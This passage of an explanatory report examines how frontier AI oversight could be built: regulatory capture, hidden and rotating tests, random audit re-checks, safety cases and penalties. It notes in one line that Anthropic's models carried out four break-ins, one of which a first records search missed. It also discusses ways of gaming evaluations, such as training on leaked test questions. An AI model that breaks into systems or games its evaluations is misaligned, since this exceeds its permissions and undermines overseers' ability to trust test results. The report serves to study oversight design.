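Some proposals would let private evaluators work without a licence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would have needed no licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

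### Who might capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. People often picture this as being too soft on companies, but George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms may also want regulation, because strict rules can keep out new competitors. These two kinds of capture call for opposite remedies, so an accusation of capture is hard to judge until the accuser specifies which kind they mean.

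Sacks mainly has the second kind in mind. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and said this was hurting startups. He repeated the charge of "regulatory capture" after Amodei proposed a federal law in November 2026, according to Axios. The proposal would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a related complaint. He accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" and wrote that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reported.

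Amodei answered Sacks's earlier charge by saying that harming startups would make little sense for Anthropic because many of them are its customers. He added that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and let any organisation that qualifies become a Frontier Lab.

These answers deal fairly well with the claim that the rules would crush ordinary startups. They are less reassuring for a company like Cohere that hopes to catch up with the leaders. Under Hassabis's plan, by the time it reached the threshold, its rivals would have helped write the tests, based on their own models and safety methods. A test that required readable reasoning, for instance, could shut out a safer design that works differently.

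The leaked bill points towards the first kind of capture, since it would have made a dangerous model harder to block. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it can tolerate. Sacks's criticism also creates a problem for his own position. If the leading companies can't be trusted to shape a law, it is not obvious why they should be trusted to police themselves under the accord he praised.

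### Small developers and people outside the industry

Even a fair standard can burden small companies more than large ones. If a full assessment cost $2 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.02% of the revenue of a $10 billion-a-year company, but 20% of the revenue of a $10 million-a-year startup. Desai warns that if small firms cannot afford to take part, the scheme will leave gaps across the market.

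A revenue limit exempts every small company, including one whose model is dangerous. Hassabis's threshold depends on what the model can do, so it could cover a ten-person team that adapted a powerful open model. This makes more sense for safety, because the harm from an attack doesn't depend on how much the developer earned. It also makes it more important to help small developers with costs, for example through free testing by the public laboratories that Hassabis wants to involve.

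The people AI affects have even less influence than small developers. Hassabis proposes a board with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He accepts that technologists should not settle the wider economic and philosophical questions alone, but he reserves no seat for workers, patients or job applicants. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

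Adding a few seats to a standards body may not be enough. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter on corporate climate standards, says companies should have no part in choosing the representatives of other groups. It also says the body should publish how it dealt with each comment, including the reasons for any rejection, and help participants who have less money. This help is particularly relevant to AI, because a large developer can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, but a disability charity usually can't.

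Some of this work can reasonably be limited to a small group of experts. A panel on biological weapons, for example, needs people who understand biology, and the details of its work should stay secret. But while experts can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, their expertise gives them no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

### When countries' rules conflict

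Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios. One set of tests would cost less than twenty, and most of the leading developers are American, but other governments may not accept American leadership. Stan notes that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations contributors expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

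The mildest conflict arises when two countries each insist on testing the same model. Governments could accept each other's tests, as American states came to do with boiler inspections, if they agreed on how to test and trusted each other's testers. They would not have to agree on how much risk to accept, because each could apply its own limit to the shared results.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A body that tests every frontier model before release will learn things about hacking and weapons that the US government may want to classify. But developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send their full safety reports to the AI Office in Brussels. If Washington classified a finding about Alder's model, Alder might have to choose between breaking American secrecy law and giving Brussels an incomplete report. European officials could then accept the model on an American assurance they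 couldn't check, or rerun the tests themselves.

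## Which design choices keep a minimum standard meaningful?

Some companies will look for the easiest way to meet a standard, no matter who writes it. Evaluators, regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to make such shortcuts harder. Each addresses a particular weakness, but most could themselves become mere paperwork.

### Re-checking a random sample

If auditors don't have time to repeat all of a company's tests, they can repeat a few, as long as the company doesn't know in advance which ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the second of their four assurance levels to reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations, to check that the company ran them as described. This makes it harder for a company to show auditors only its good results, as Arconic did with its fire tests.

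Suppose that 10% of Birch's many claims about its tests are false, and that re-testing a false claim always exposes it. The chance that one randomly chosen claim is true is 0.9, and the chance that two are both true is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The chance that all 20 claims in a sample are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the chance of catching at least one false claim is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

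| Situation | Chance of catching at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% of claims are false, and the auditor picks 20 at random | 88% |
| The same, but a re-test exposes a false claim only half the time | 64% |
| Only 2% of claims are false | 33% |
| One claim in 100 is false | 20% |
| Birch picks the 20 claims | As low as zero |

In the last case, Birch offers 20 true claims. It could get the same result less obviously by removing some claims as confidential before letting the auditor draw at random.

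Random re-checks are much better at catching a company that misreports routinely than one that misreports only its most important result. An auditor could therefore re-test every claim that a release decision depends on and sample the rest. Brundage and colleagues warn that even then, the audit would miss problems in systems the auditor did not sample.

The best evidence for re-checking audits comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which re-checks were one of four changes that led auditors to report pollution more truthfully. The unannounced audits that EU law introduced after the PIP scandal work in a similar way, because manufacturers cannot prepare for them.

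A re-check of an AI model could still become a formality. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor has to accept some difference between the original score and the repeat. If the auditor accepts a large enough difference, every claim will pass. Auditors can guard against this by setting the allowed difference beforehand and publishing how many re-checks failed.

### Hidden and rotating tests

Some evaluators, such as SecureBio, keep test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites research finding that leaked questions inflate larger models' scores more than smaller models'.

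Test questions are hard to keep private because an evaluator testing a company's model normally sends them to the company's servers, where the company could read and store them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at the questions, keep them or train on them without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest planting marked items in a test so that evaluators can detect whether a model was trained on it.

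*Double Blind Evals* proposes a technical solution that relies less on promises. The evaluator writes the test using a mock version of the model's interface. The model and the questions then go over encrypted connections into a secure enclave, a part of a computer that shields its contents from outsiders. The test runs there without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried other software for tests that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

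Keeping a test secret also hides the evaluator's mistakes and conflicts of interest. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a hidden mathematics test, only after OpenAI had announced its score. An internal review later found errors in some of the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that a private test gives whoever runs it too much authority, because outsiders can't tell whether a better score reflects a better model or a favourable choice of questions.

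One compromise is to keep the test secret only until everyone has taken it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which developers submit a fixed version of their model before seeing any tasks. An independent body runs every model with the same software and then publishes the tasks and the code. Anyone can then look for errors, but the next exam needs new tasks.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) compares similar arrangements in another field and concludes that later publication suits science, while lasting secrecy suits a single purchase or regulatory approval, where a valid decision matters more than long-term research. Because a regulator of frontier AI would have to make such decisions repeatedly, it would probably need a private set of current questions, a published set of retired ones, and an outside reviewer with confidential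 access to the current set.

Test questions need to be replaced regularly because each use is another chance for them to leak. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models in several languages, keeps its live questions private and publishes its methods, results and some examples. But it doesn't rotate the questions, which it lists as a weakness. An evaluator who used the same private questions for years could keep calling the test hidden long after developers had learned what was in it. New questions may be easier or harder than old ones, so evaluators would also need to run both sets on the same model before comparing scores across years.

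### Comply or explain

Any rule that applies to every evaluation will sometimes fit badly. Under "comply or explain", a company may depart from a rule if it says so publicly and gives its reasons. Britain adopted this approach for the boards of listed companies in the early 1990s, and many countries copied it. In AI, it could let evaluators drop an outdated method that a standard still requires.

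Brundage and colleagues argue that so few people understand frontier AI that a long waiting period for former employees of AI companies, meant to keep auditors independent, might exclude too many of them from auditing. They propose that an audit firm could instead give someone who recently left an AI company a narrow technical task under someone else's leadership, provided that the firm justified and prominently disclosed this.

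Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the governance code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that contained very little information for shareholders. Shareholders seemed to do little about this.

Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the others, including those that followed it mechanically. This supports giving companies some freedom to depart from the code, although good managers might be better at both running a company and explaining their decisions.

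An AI company could easily write the same kind of empty explanation. Birch might say that four days of testing were "proportionate to the nature of the release", and the hospital would learn nothing from that. In a useful explanation, Birch would say what the evaluator could not test in four days, what Birch did instead and when it would allow a full evaluation.

Someone also has to be able to reject a bad explanation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against the company's claim, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Some rules should probably allow no exceptions. One candidate is a ban on paying an evaluator more for a favourable result, since it is hard to think of a good reason for doing so.

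### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse whenever a product changes in an important way, which would require someone to examine the product again. Such a rule might have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose certification plans still described the old version of MCAS, its flight-control software.

A finding might depend on the model version, its safety settings and how customers reach it. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor settings that can change from day to day. It is hard to decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate.

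The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives a fairly detailed list of triggers for reassessment, including a new model version, different instructions, new tools or permissions, use by new groups of customers, and a serious incident or near miss. AIUC would usually reassess only what the change affected, if the company being assessed could show that the rest was the same. This saves money, but it also gives that company a reason to describe every change as small.

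AIUC's own certification, AIUC-1, already requires regular retesting. It has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as data leaks and unauthorised actions, according to Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An auditor reviews the company every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a certified company. Most certifiers return much less often, but a company that updated its agent every week would still release about a dozen versions between tests.

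AIUC has a large commercial interest in the result. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. The certified company chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies, and the Council on Foreign Relations article made the same comparison about an industry-funded standards body. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord for not defining who is qualified to assess AI.

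AIUC's founders argue that careless certification would cost them money, because they would bear losses on the agents they insure. Boiler insurers had the same incentive. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security tests, says AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk. If so, AIUC could lose future business over a bad certificate, but the insurer would bear most of the immediate loss.

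Other organisations now support the scheme. BSI, Britain's national standards body, offers the certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributed to the standard, lets certified companies display the mark in its public registry. Their support suggests that businesses want such a certificate, but a buyer can't tell from it whether certified agents cause less harm.

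Reviews after incidents also depend on someone noticing the incident and classifying it honestly. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four break-ins by its models. AIUC suggests that companies use a common minimum classification that records what failed, what harm followed and how long detection took. This would make it harder to avoid a review by giving a serious failure a harmless name.

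### Arguments in place of checklists

A company can complete every item on a checklist and still miss a danger that its writers never considered. A safety case is meant to prevent this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases have become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers.

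MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, divides a safety case into claim, argument and evidence. A simplified case for Alder's model might look like this:

- **Claim:** releasing the model will not give novices serious help in making a dangerous virus.
- **Argument:** the model can offer only limited help, and its safeguards block most of that.
- **Evidence:** the model's score on questions about virus experiments, a study of novices who used it, and a record of attempts to get past the safeguards.

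A critic can challenge each part of the argument. The novices may have had too little time, or the attackers too little skill. A critic could also object that the argument ignores the possibility that someone might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Alder would have to answer this objection even if no checklist mentioned theft.

But a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find such hazards.

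The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by each organisation that worked on the safety case:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.
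- The Ministry of Defence's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the loss.

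In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod safety case had little to do with flying the aircraft. It took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. An inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already found that safety cases were too bureaucratic, that companies relied on outsiders to write them, and that auditors checked the process without assessing the quality of the safety cases.

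Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people wrote and used them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", since the old name encouraged authors to assume that the aircraft was safe. The armed forces or their regulator, rather than the manufacturer, would write them, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each case would be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, and staff would keep it up to date. The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to another of his speeches, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary.

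The problem has persisted in other industries. In June 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, replaced its guidance on safety cases, partly to turn them back into documents that help people run a site safely, rather than ones written mainly to satisfy the regulator (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). The new guidance, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the mistakes made with the Nimrod, 17 years after the Nimrod review.

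Frontier AI developers already write their own safety cases, so bringing the work in-house would not solve the main problem. Birch's engineers know the model best, but they also want to release it. Haddon-Cave cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it. An embedded evaluator could be the second person if the company had to publish the evaluator's objections and its own replies.

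### What happens when a company fails

All of these safeguards produce findings, but a company can ignore a finding that has no consequences. Publication is the easiest consequence to impose. It doesn't require a court, and it can work quickly if customers or journalists notice.

The evidence that publication makes people safer is mixed even for restaurant hygiene grades, which are much easier to understand than a report on a frontier model. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that this reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used more data and found no evidence that the grades had worked. They attributed the apparent drop to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before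 the grades appeared.

Losing insurance or a contract costs a company money directly. An insurer could refuse to cover, or charge more to cover, a company that had not met a standard. This is not yet common in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that don't mention it, so insurers neither measure it nor charge for it. Some insurers have begun excluding AI from their policies. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

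AIUC, which led that report, would gain from a larger market for AI insurance, but the report openly describes the limits of insurance. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues think ordinary insurance will not be enough for the largest dangers, such as biological weapons. They suggest a fund shared by the frontier developers, with governments covering the most extreme losses.

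Customers can apply similar pressure by making an audit a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. But a government that depends on a particular model may find it hard to stop using it if the developer refuses an audit. Neither insurers nor customers have much power over a developer that keeps its best models for internal use.

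Legal penalties can reach such a developer if the law covers internal use. Workplace safety provides some evidence that penalties matter. Amelia Haviland and colleagues studied manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005 and found that injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. They found no such fall after inspections without a penalty. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so the penalised workplaces had more to fix.

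A penalty also has to be large enough to deter companies. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million threshold. For a larger company, a court order delaying a release would probably be a much stronger threat. But a regulator may hesitate to seek one over a late report or a missing signature, so it would also need smaller penalties that it was willing to impose often.

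The ratings below describe the best evidence for each choice. Most of it comes from outside AI.

| Design choice | Rating | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-checking | Experimental | The Gujarat trial, which combined it with three other changes |
| Hidden and rotating tests | Observational | Leaked questions made scores unreliable, but nobody has shown that hiding them makes models safer |
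| Comply or explain | Observational | British companies often gave empty explanations, though those with genuine reasons performed well |
| Expiry and review after incidents | Only argued | AIUC-1 requires regular retesting, but its effect on harm is unknown |
| Safety cases | Only argued | Haddon-Cave's judgement that a careful one would have saved the Nimrod |
| Publication | Observational | Conflicting studies of restaurant grades |
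| Loss of insurance or contracts | Only argued | The history of boiler insurance is encouraging, but does not isolate the effect |
| Legal penalties | Observational | Injuries fell after inspections with penalties; the randomised studies tested inspections, not fines |
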